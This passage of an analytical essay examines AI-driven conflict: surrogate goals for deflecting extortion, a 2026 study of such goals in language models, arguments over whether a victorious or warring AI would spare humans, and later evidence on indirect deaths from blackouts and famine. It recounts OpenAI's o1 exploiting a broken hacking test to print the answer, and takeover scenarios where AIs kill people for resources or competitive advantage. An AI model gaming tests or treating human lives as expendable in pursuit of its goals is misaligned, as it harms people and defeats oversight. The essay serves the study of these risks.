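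Suppose that, in the earlier example, the defender concedes half the time and the attacker always carries out its threat after a refusal. The defender loses 55 on average (half of 10 plus half of 100) when people are the hostages, but only 5 by its original values when the sphere is the hostage. If the attacker also loses 4 by making the sphere, it still gains 3 on average, so it has no reason to punish the change. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* recommends that the AI care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal, so that the attacker has a positive reason to switch.

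Researchers have begun to test part of this plan. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted language models to give in to both threats equally often.

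Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, and so did a method that called the model three times. The first call checked for a threat to burn money, the second rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and the third responded to the rewrite. The third call contained no hint that the original threat was harmless, so nothing in it would lead the model to discount the threat. The three-call method also had the smallest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%.

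This is decent evidence that developers can build the behavior into a language model, at least when the model can only give in or refuse. But nobody in the experiment played the attacker, so it doesn't show that a real attacker would switch to the harmless threat.

A surrogate goal, such as preventing platinum spheres, may fail to divert threats away from people. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn what an agent values largely from its behavior. If an AI spends nothing on preventing the spheres, observers have little reason to believe that it minds them, but spending a lot wastes resources. This problem would be smaller if AI systems could inspect each other's goals directly. An attacker may also still prefer to threaten people because it knows something the defender doesn't, such as a cheap way to make the pathogen. The defender could make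 threats involving the sphere more tempting, but it would then lose more to extortion.

In a war, a surrogate goal can divert an attacker only if the attacker threatens people purely for leverage. If it also wants the land they live on, a platinum sphere is no substitute. Surrogate goals also don't stop extortion from working. An attacker that gained power stations from every successful threat could eventually become strong enough to kill people without bargaining.

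Developers might rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that takes the sensible-sounding precaution of forbidding its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

### When a threat fails

Schelling observes that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the threat of German violence was enough to make it submit. Likewise, in the pathogen example, nobody dies if the defender concedes. People die when the defender won't give in and the attacker can't back down.

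The hostages could die even if each side made a sensible choice. An attacker can make its threat believable by building a system that carries it out automatically, and a defender can discourage attackers by firmly refusing to concede, but if such an attacker threatens such a defender, the hostages are killed. An attacker that wrongly believed the defender would concede half the time would expect to gain 3 from making the threat. If the defender always refused, the attacker would lose 4 and the defender 100.

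Superintelligence might reduce such misjudgments, but even superintelligent parties could fail to reach a deal because of timing. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down if it found that the other had committed too, but that would give the other a reason to make high demands. Under one proposal, both would agree in advance that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept the result. This could save a great many bystanders if the loser of the simulation kept its word.

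The losses from a failed bargain may also grow enormously as the parties become more capable, according to a research agenda from the EA Foundation. Human coercers have often hurt some people to frighten others. Schelling argues that the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was the survivors in Tokyo. An attacker with drones could destroy one city and then wait for the defender's response. A contagious pathogen can't be used this way, because the attacker may be unable to stop it after the first million deaths. If the defender surrendered a week after the release, that might save no one. Some kinds of ecological damage might be just as hard to stop.

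## Would AI combatants pay the cost of sparing bystanders?

People can also die in a war without anyone threatening them or wanting them dead. An AI expanding its industry could take the land, sunlight and air they depend on. Leaving them enough to live on would slow it down, so their survival may depend on how much the AI would lose from the delay and how much, if anything, it is willing to give up.

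### The price in peacetime

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would kill them even if it had no enemies. It could burn living things for energy. It would also want the Sun's energy, and enclosing the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would freeze the Earth. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might endanger the first. Killing people might be easier than guarding against that forever.

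The energy in living things is the weakest of these reasons. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not redone in years, that burning a square meter of the biosphere would give about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. If so, everything alive on Earth holds about ten days' worth of the planet's sunlight, and the Sun emits that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Soares answers that an AI could harvest both the sunlight and the living things. That is true of an AI with no concern for living things, but so little energy is at stake that a very small reason to leave them alone would be enough.

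Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

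An AI that delayed a month to spare bystanders would give up only a tiny share of what it could gain in the long run. Even if it could travel between galaxies, the expansion of the universe would eventually carry some of them out of reach. If it lost those galaxies at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would forfeit about one part in 120 billion of them.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI cared even slightly whether people lived, that would matter more than the resources. Another commenter made a similar argument about the fear of a second superintelligence, saying that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

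In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would probably give up well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. He sees perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have some small motivation to keep people alive. If they do, he sees about a 20% chance that it would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and works. He still expects about half of all people to die after an AI takeover. These numbers are guesses, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort".

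### Would slight concern be enough?

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that superintelligences would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else in it, though many people expect them to. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it in a Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of the light it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay for something he doesn't want just because it is cheap.

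Some readers thought the comparison unfair, since Arnault does give money to charity and people would only be asking to keep sunlight they already have. One suggested imagining that Arnault took over your company when it earned $77 a year and built it into an enormous business, and that you then asked him for a $77 pension. Most people would expect him to agree, but they would be counting on ordinary human decency, which an AI might lack. Yudkowsky claims only that the solar system's large size doesn't help people unless the AI cares about them, and he seems to be right about that.

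People might instead hope to trade work for their sunlight, but an AI that could get more from the sunlight than people could offer for it would do best to keep it. Under the law of comparative advantage, a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the law compares trading with not trading. It doesn't cover the option of Freedonia taking Sylvania's land and using it better.

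A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a different objection, that an AI could value people slightly and still give up nothing to spare them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but spends it all on peaches. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that slightly liked having people around might like another galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that he had in mind an AI that would actually make small sacrifices when the choice came up. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

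Both kinds of mind seem possible, and we can't tell from the argument which kind training would produce. Christiano's main evidence is humans, who he thinks would spend well over a millionth of their resources protecting creatures too weak to demand it. But humans are only one species, and they spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them.

Even an AI that cared about humans might not preserve them as they are. In the discussion below his post, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would save existing humans, because the AI might prefer an improved version. Similarly, people who decided to preserve nature might change it a great deal, for example to end the suffering of wild animals.

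An AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it. Christiano suggests that a civilization that had survived could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and offer resources to those that treated people kindly. An AI that had really won might then treat people kindly because it couldn't rule out being in such a simulation. Greenblatt adds that the AI might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Soares doubts that simulators would care enough about humans in particular to pay for them. He thinks an AI might plausibly sell stored copies of human minds to aliens, but he would still consider those people dead.

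Yudkowsky and Soares have not become much more optimistic since. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that people might survive in some unusual scenarios, but think it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI would kill everyone. They compare such survival to drinking poison and being saved by a miracle cure that leaves you paralyzed.

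The peacetime argument therefore gives good reason to think that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but it can't show whether the AI would choose to spare them. It also rests on the assumption that the AI can wait without serious loss.

### What a delay costs in a war

Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The AIs would lose almost nothing if they all delayed their expansion by a few days to spare humans, but if only one delayed, its rival may take a much larger share of everything.

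How much larger depends on how fast their industries grow. As an illustration, take two AI powers with equal output, and let both double their output every *T* months. One of them stops expanding for *d* months to avoid killing people, and then carries on as before. Its share of their joint output falls from 50% to

1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

and stays there.

| Doubling time | Share after pausing for a day | Share after pausing for a month | Share after pausing for a year |
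|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 49.95% | 49% | 33% |
| Six months | 49.9% | 47% | 20% |
| One month | 49% | 33% | 0.02% |
| One week | 48% | 5% | Almost nothing |

The one-year row is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. The one-week row is more speculative, though Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that physical infrastructure might double in weeks at the limits of technology.

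Even a drop from 50% to 47% of output would change an AI's decision about whether to pause. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of output and the winner took everything, pausing would reduce the AI's expected winnings by about 3% of the entire prize. That is almost 30 million times the billionth it might lose from the same pause in peacetime. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people would refuse, unless the expected reward from a simulator or an alien were enormous.

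Battles can also magnify small differences. In the engineer Frederick Lanchester's simple model, every weapon on one side can fire at every weapon on the other, and a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its number of weapons. If one side paused its growth for a month while its rival's output kept doubling every six months, the rival would have 12% more output. If that gave the rival 12% more weapons of the same quality, it would be about 26% stronger.

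The gap could widen further if growth accelerated. Forethought explains that when two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger one pulls away. Its simplest model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Say the AI that paused has an output of 100 and its rival 112. By the time the first reaches 500, the rival has reached about 1,080, and the share of the one that paused has fallen from 47% to 32%.

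A leading AI could pause its growth to spare bystanders and still stay ahead, but only if its lead was longer than the pause. If output doubled every six months, an AI with nine times its rival's output would be 19 months ahead. It could stop growing for a month and still have 89% of their combined output. If output doubled every week, the same AI would be only 22 days ahead, and a month's pause would leave it with less than a third of the combined output.

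These calculations probably exaggerate how much an AI would lose by sparing people when growth is very fast. They use a one-month pause whatever the doubling time, but an industry that doubled every week could also build shelters very quickly. Christiano thought that people who expect extremely rapid progress should expect a delay of hours or days. At a weekly doubling time, a day's pause leaves the AI with 48%, compared with 5% after a month's pause. A month might still be realistic if the length of the pause depended on something other than industry, such as how fast billions of people can move.

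A side's share of output is also an imperfect predictor of whether it would win, especially in a short war. In a long war, both sides might run out of room to grow. The side that had paused could then catch up, unless its rival had already claimed the best territory. Forethought considers it an open question whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources.

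Soares told Christiano that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. If so, the fighting would end soon, and the winner could then spare any surviving bystanders using no more resources than it would need in peacetime. An even contest would be worse for bystanders than a lopsided one, because neither side could relax until it ended.

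An AI that cared about bystanders might wait until it had won the war to act on that concern, and the bystanders might die before then. In a forum debate about whether AIs would be slightly kind, one contributor worried that competition would erode small amounts of concern, because AIs that were better at seizing resources would spread and build successors like themselves. The contributor noted that a patient AI could avoid this by competing as ruthlessly as everyone else and acting on its values much later.

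The race could happen even if only some AIs were greedy. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all of it, and he expects companies to build such AIs because persistent ones solve harder problems and earn more. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a hacking test in 2024 where the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started the program itself and had it print the secret answer. This is good evidence that training can make an AI persistent at a task, but weak evidence that such an AI would want all the sunlight. Still, Greenblatt points out that if only some AIs want to expand quickly, the expansion will happen unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. An AI content with a small share might then have to expand to protect it.

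States that controlled their AI would have different incentives. Their leaders need breathable air and food, so they would sacrifice a great deal to keep at least part of the Earth livable. They might still accept damage that fell mainly on the enemy or on neutral countries, especially if they thought a month's delay would lose them the war.

### Could rivals agree to wait together?

If both sides paused for a month, neither would gain on the other. Each would keep its 50% and lose only the tiny amount that it would lose from the same delay in peacetime. This is probably the best reply to Christiano's worry about war, but it works only if the two sides can make an agreement they both trust.

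The next table shows why, assuming a one-month pause and output that doubles every six months. It also assumes that one side's restraint alone can't save people, because both sides' industries share an atmosphere.

| | B pauses | B keeps expanding |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50% each, and people survive | A 47%, B 53%, and people die |
| **A keeps expanding** | A 53%, B 47%, and people die | 50% each, and people die |

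Suppose A values human survival *v* percent as much as the whole prize. If A expects B to pause, A gets 50 + *v* by pausing too and 53 by cheating, so it will pause only if *v* is more than 3. With a weekly doubling time, *v* would have to be more than 45. If A expects B to cheat, A gains nothing by pausing.

Two AIs that cared only slightly about people would therefore both keep expanding. They would end up with the same shares as if both had paused, but everyone would be dead, which neither wanted. A binding agreement would solve this because neither side could pause alone or cheat. Each would then be choosing between a 50% share with people alive and a 50% share with people dead, so slight concern would again be enough to make it pause. An AI with no concern for people would need another reason to sign. A rival that cared about people could offer it something in return, although that would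 also encourage extortion.

To enforce such an agreement, each side would have to notice cheating before the cheater gained much of an advantage. If output doubled every six months, a side that cheated for a week before being caught would gain less than 3% in output. The other side could then resume expanding, having lost little. If output doubled every week, a week's cheating would double the cheater's output. To keep the gain below 3%, the other side would have to check every six and a half hours.

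The inspectors would also need to know what to look for. Large factories are hard to hide on the Earth's surface because they use a lot of energy and give off heat, but they might be easier to hide underground or far out in space. Research is harder to check, because an AI that had stopped building could spend the month designing better weapons on computers it already owned. An agreement could cover computers too, or it could let both sides continue their research, which would favor whichever side was better at it.

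Superintelligences might have ways to trust each other that people lack. One proposal is that they inspect each other's code, or build a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. Forethought also mentions that countries might use AI to make credible commitments. Nobody has shown that any of this would work between enemies. An AI could show its rival trustworthy code while a different system ran its army, so each side would need to know what was running on all of the other's computers, which few combatants would allow during a war.

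Outsiders could undermine an agreement even if both signatories kept it. Binder thinks that if the United States and China both gave up automated industry, they would still have to stop every other country from developing it, and that the temptation would never fade. A one-month pause is much easier to keep than a permanent ban, but an outsider whose output grew fast enough could still gain a lot during it. Suppose two large powers each have 45% of output and a third party has 10%. If only the large powers pause for a month, the third party's share rises to 11% if its output doubles every six months, and to 69% if it doubles every week.

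The stronger AIs might have a reason to cooperate if they feared becoming the weaker ones later. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Everyone might therefore prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. An AI that expected to be weaker one day could likewise support a rule that the strong spare the weak, and people might benefit from that rule.

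Forethought thinks this reasoning could fail if the bloc shared an ideology, or if a single government was strong enough to stop its members from breaking away. The AIs could also adopt a rule that protected only other AIs, since each might one day be weak itself but would never be human.

### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI that wanted people to survive could save them without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt estimates that leaving the Earth undamaged would take the most resources, though still less than a billionth of what an AI would eventually have. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) would take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

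| Way of sparing people | What it leaves them with |
|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth habitable | Their homes, other living things, and some ability to support themselves |
| Shelters on Earth | Their bodies and perhaps their families, with air and food supplied by the AI |
| Moving them into space | Much the same, but with no way back if the AI uses up the Earth |
| Uploading | A digital mind, if the AI runs it |

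Leaving the Earth habitable is the only one of these that would look like survival to most people. It would mean doing more of the industrial growth in space, and Greenblatt, replying to a reader, guessed that the resulting delay would probably be less than a year. A year's delay would be trivial in peacetime, but in a war between equals whose output doubled every six months, it would leave the AI that accepted it with only 20% of their combined output.

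Sheltering people would require a shorter pause in the AI's expansion. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, stop only while people moved in, and then finish expanding. In his notes, he says the AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while the people inside stayed alive. Yudkowsky points out that a human body uses only about 100 watts. All human bodies together therefore need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take more sunlight than that, because crops waste most of the light they receive.

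Moving everyone into shelters would be harder than supplying the energy. Sheltering 8 billion people within a month would mean moving about 3,000 of them every second. Many would be ill, far from a road, or unwilling to go with a machine that had just taken over their country. An AI in a hurry could leave them outside, so even a successful shelter program might prevent human extinction but still let billions die. A rival could also attack the shelters or cut off their supplies, and the people inside could do nothing about it.

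Moving people off the planet would take longer at first, because the AI would also have to build rockets and artificial habitats. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought an AI that cared only slightly about people would not go that far. Breathable air and food would be expensive manufactured goods in an economy that was taking the Earth apart, and an AI willing to pay a dollar to save someone would not buy them a place in space. Greenblatt is more optimistic about the long run. He thinks a patient AI could give people a whole star a few decades later and lose very little, because the early delay is what sets it back most. In a war, though, that early delay would be the most dangerous part for the AI.

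Uploading fits a war better than the other options. Once an AI had scanned someone's brain, it could store copies in several places and would no longer need to protect that person's air or food. An AI that cared about people but couldn't risk slowing down might therefore scan as many as it could and plan to revive them after the war. It would still have to reach them first, and Greenblatt thinks uploading might cause about as much delay as shelters. Nobody can upload a human brain today, so the AI would also have to invent the technology.

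People disagree about whether an uploaded person has survived. Greenblatt counts uploading as death only if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over. One reader objected that consent would mean little if an AI had left the person no alternatives except death or life in a bare shelter. Another pointed out that some religious people would choose ordinary death over being uploaded.

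The AI would also have to run the uploads. It could keep them switched off until it met an alien willing to trade for them, but that might never happen. Greenblatt agrees that an upload nobody ever switches on is dead, but thinks running them would take so few resources that any motive would be enough. That seems reasonable for a victor with a galaxy's resources. During the war, however, the same computers could be used to plan attacks, and if the AI that held the scans lost, its rival would have no reason to keep them.

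## How many people could die from the loss of power, food and trade?

People living in an AI's shelters would depend on machines for air and food, and city dwellers already depend on them for water, heat and food. A war that stopped those machines could kill many more people than its weapons did. Researchers usually estimate such indirect deaths by counting excess deaths, which *Counting the dead and making the dead count* explains as all deaths in a period minus the number expected without the disaster. This avoids deciding what killed each person, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of how many would have died anyway.

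### How a blackout kills

Water is usually the first serious problem. Electric pumps push it to taps and carry sewage away. Once the storage tanks are empty, often within a day or two, people start drinking from rivers that may now contain the city's sewage. Hospitals switch to generators, but these need diesel, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. Insulin and vaccines spoil in warm refrigerators. Shops can't take card payments, so people without cash may be unable to buy food. An average city has about three days' supply of food, according to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

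Farms fail more slowly. American crop production got about 20% of its energy from electricity in 2012, and irrigation depends on it especially, according to *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021). A planted field can survive a blackout, but farmers need diesel to harvest it and trucks to take the grain to a mill. The next year's crop also suffers, because fertilizer factories have stopped. Even if they still had power, countries that import most of their food could go hungry if the foreign ports, banks and shipping companies they rely on failed.

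Short blackouts kill few people. In August 2003 a power line in the United States touched a tree, and most of the Northeast lost power. Protective equipment shut the system down before anything broke, so engineers had it running again within two days. The danger comes from damage that takes months to repair. Large transformers, for example, are often built to order and take one to two years to make.

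### Iraq and Ukraine

In early 1991 an American-led coalition bombed power stations, refineries and other infrastructure in Iraq, where 70% of people lived in cities. Human Rights Watch's *Objects Attacked* reports that UN visitors in March found irrigation pumps without power and harvesting machines without fuel. Months later Iraq was still generating only about 20% of its prewar electricity, according to Cormick's account of findings by researchers from Harvard and elsewhere.

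That team surveyed 9,034 households across the country and found that 93 of every 1,000 babies were dying before their first birthday (CESR, *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis*, 1991). *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Daponte, 1993) used the survey to estimate indirect deaths at all ages. Daponte first projected Iraq's 1987 census forward and calculated that about 110,000 people would have died in 1991 without a war, with infant mortality of 37 per 1,000. She then combined the survey's death rates for children with standard life tables, which show how death rates at different ages are typically related. She estimated that the war's effects on health caused about 111,000 extra deaths, 70,000 of them among children under 15, roughly doubling the number of deaths in Iraq.

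The estimate for children has better support than the one for adults, because the team surveyed only births and child deaths. It still probably undercounted child deaths, since it threw out incomplete records, which made up 0.6% of births but 4.4% of deaths. A separate estimate in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cited in World's Water's *US destroys Iraq water systems*, was 47,000 extra child deaths in the first eight months of 1991. That fits fairly well with Daponte's figure for the whole year.

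It is harder to say how many of these people died because of the bombing. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, and by the time the bombing started, a UN embargo had cut the government's monthly food allocations to 39% of their earlier level. According to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' organization, sanctions also stopped Iraq from buying the spare parts and chlorine it needed to make its water safe again. The 111,000 deaths are therefore better evidence of what happens when a country loses its infrastructure and can't get help than of what bombing a grid does alone.

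Estimates for the years that followed vary widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths of children under five between 1991 and 1998, and another of at most 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. Later surveys found no lasting rise in child mortality, and in 2017 researchers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey behind the highest figures. The 1991 team said it had worked without government interference.

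Ukraine's power cuts have been less deadly so far. In December 2015 a Russian cyberattack cut power to more than 200,000 people, but only for several hours. Missiles and drones have done far more harm. Russia began a sustained campaign against the grid in October 2022, and in the spring of 2024 it destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. During the winter of 2025–26, Arab News described a family in Kyiv who had gone seventeen and a half hours without light or heat and were using bricks to warm one small room. Most of the city's tower blocks had no power for most of the day.

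People have certainly died as a result, but nobody has a good count. There has been no sign of a rise in deaths like Iraq's in 1991. Ukraine could import electricity, transformers and generators from the rest of Europe. It also grows far more food than it eats, and people could leave the worst-hit cities. The two cases suggest that the number of deaths depends less on how much of a grid an enemy destroys than on whether anyone can repair it and bring in supplies.

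### Indirect deaths for each direct death

Researchers often estimate indirect deaths by multiplying direct deaths by a fixed ratio. The most common ratio comes from the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative against armed violence. It reported in 2008 that most recent conflicts with good data had between 3 and 15 indirect deaths for each direct one, and suggested 4 as a reasonable average. In 2023 the Costs of War project at Brown University used that average to estimate 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen since 2001. The project extrapolated this figure from other wars rather than counting the deaths.

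The ratio of indirect to direct deaths is uncertain even for a single war. The table divides Daponte's estimate of 111,000 indirect deaths in Iraq by four estimates of direct deaths. These come from Daponte, Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003), and the Iraqi government, as reported in MERIP's *The Other Face of War* (1991). Daponte's range for soldiers is cited in *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths*.

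| Direct deaths included | Number | Indirect deaths for each direct death |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians (Daponte) | About 3,700 | 30 |
| Civilians (Iraqi government) | 7,000 | 16 |
| Civilians and soldiers (Conetta) | 24,000–30,000 | About 4 |
| Civilians and soldiers (Daponte) | 53,000–67,000 | About 2 |

None of these rows includes the thousands of people who died in the uprisings after the war.

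Gaza shows how inaccurate a ratio taken from other wars can be. In July 2024 a letter in *The Lancet* assumed four indirect deaths for each of the roughly 37,000 deaths reported by then, and suggested that the war might eventually cause 186,000 deaths in total. Michael Spagat later led a survey of 2,000 households in Gaza, which estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 8,540 extra non-violent ones up to early January 2025. That is about one indirect death for every nine violent ones, whereas the standard ratio would have meant about 300,000 indirect deaths. The ratio was probably low because Gaza's population is young and aid and medical care had not completely stopped. The survey also ended months before famine was confirmed in Gaza City in August 2025, so the final ratio will be higher.

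Sudan's figures don't yet give a reliable ratio of indirect to violent deaths. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine compared overlapping lists of the dead and estimated that 61,000 people died in Khartoum state in the first 14 months of the war, 26,000 of them from violence. Some of the other 35,000 would have died even in peacetime, but it is hard to estimate how many because so many people had fled. Surveys can also be disputed, as *Public health, conflict and human rights* notes of a 2006 survey that put Iraqi deaths after the American invasion at about 650,000. It argues, however, that most studies greatly underestimate the toll of war because they miss indirect deaths.

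For a war between AI powers, any ratio of indirect to direct deaths could be as misleading as the civilian share of deaths. If only robots fought, there might be no direct deaths, so multiplying direct deaths by four would give an estimate of zero indirect deaths, even if the war had cut off the water supply to a billion people. It makes more sense to start from what people would lose and for how long.

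### Would a long blackout kill 90% of Americans?

A widely repeated forecast is that a year-long blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans. The forecast usually concerns a blackout caused by an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that can damage electronics across a continent.

The estimate that an EMP attack would kill 90% of Americans within a year comes from a novel, *One Second After*. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett, who had read it before publication, described it at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008. He asked William Graham, who chaired a government commission on EMP, whether the death toll was realistic. Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He said there was no experience to go on, but guessed that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population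 at the time.

Later accounts made this sound more like a finding. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes the exchange but introduces it as a warning from Graham. Power Magazine's *Expert*, which has the 90% figure in its headline, reports that when a senator asked former CIA director James Woolsey what a blackout of a year or two would do, Woolsey pointed to the commission's 2008 report. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, was vaguer and put its estimate at tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for over a year.

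Graham's estimate of 30 million survivors seems too low. Wood compared a blacked-out America to the country in the 1880s, when it supported more than 50 million people and exported grain. Those Americans had horses and wells, and many knew how to farm without engines, so the comparison doesn't show that 50 million would survive today. But modern Americans would have better seeds, some working vehicles, and a lot of stored grain.

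Measured death rates are far lower. Hurricane Maria cut off power to almost all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some homes waited nearly a year to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about 0.09% of the population, which is a thousandth of the 90% forecast. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. Iraq lost about 0.6% of its population to the health effects of the 1991 war, and the same share of the US population would be about 2 million people. But Puerto Rico got fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, and a whole continent without power might get very little help.

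A single pulse is also unlikely to disable the whole grid for a year. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out street lights, tripped circuit breakers, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telecommunications relay in Hawaii, 1,400 kilometers away, according to Physics Today. Hawaii did not lose its grid. Modern electronics are more delicate, however, and Graham told Congress that the commission could not afford comprehensive tests. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded that a pulse could black out a region but would probably destroy few large transformers.

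The 90% figure is therefore a guess that a witness endorsed, and it is probably much too high for any blackout that people have studied closely. Wood's estimate of tens of millions of deaths is also a guess, but it is more defensible if the whole country lost power for a year and no help came.

### Farming without electricity or industry

The most detailed study of harvests after a worldwide loss of electricity is *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). Several of the researchers came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe. The team collected data on corn, rice, soybean and wheat yields in small squares of farmland all over the world. They fitted a statistical model relating those yields to fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they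 set the inputs to the levels farmers would have after the disaster and calculated the new yields.

In the first year, farmers still have enough fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticides, and powered irrigation pumps stop. Soybean yields fall by 15% and wheat yields by 37%, with rice and corn in between. Once all stocks run out, cattle pull the plows and their manure is the only fertilizer. Yields are then 35% to 48% below normal, depending on the crop. North America and Oceania lose almost 48%, while Africa, where farmers use fewer industrial inputs, loses about 26%. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%.

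The model fits today's yields reasonably well overall but fits low yields poorly, and those matter most here. It also implies that rice would grow better without pesticides, which is hard to believe. Moersdorf and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the losses because they had no global data on improved crop varieties. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial farming, was a 60% drop. Comparing rich and poor farms is also a problem, because a farmer who has always plowed with oxen owns oxen and knows how to use them, while a farmer in Iowa whose tractor has run out of diesel probably has neither the animals nor the skill.

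Even so, halving the harvest need not starve half of humanity. About 55% of the calories in the world's crops now feed people directly, and another 36% feed animals, which return only about 4% as meat, milk and eggs. If harvests halved but people ate everything fit for them, including the animals' share, they would get about 45% of today's crop calories instead of 59%. That is roughly three-quarters of the present food supply, which would be enough to keep almost everyone alive if it reached them. (It leaves nothing for the oxen except grass and crop waste.)

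Getting food to people without fuel or electricity would be the hard part. ALLFED's *Non food needs if industry is disabled* suggests moving people to the food in ships refitted with sails, and finds that nearly everyone could have water, heating and transport in the short and medium term. That finding is about what is physically possible, and somebody would still have to organize the voyages and persuade the people at the destination to share.

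Some researchers think such plans expect too much of society. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk*, point out that existing models of disaster psychology assume stable institutions and a coordinated recovery, which a long global breakdown might not allow. A critic quoted in *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (Advanced Science News) said that agriculture "is not a command-and-control sector" and that farmers respond to economic incentives. It is unclear what those incentives would be if money had stopped working.

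*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the reverse case, in which the United States loses all its farming and foreign trade but keeps its industry. Large food reserves would give the country time to build up other sources of food. The study leaves out war damage, though it notes that a real war would cause some. A country with either farms or factories has some way to feed itself, so a war would be worst for bystanders if it took away both.

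### Nuclear war and famine

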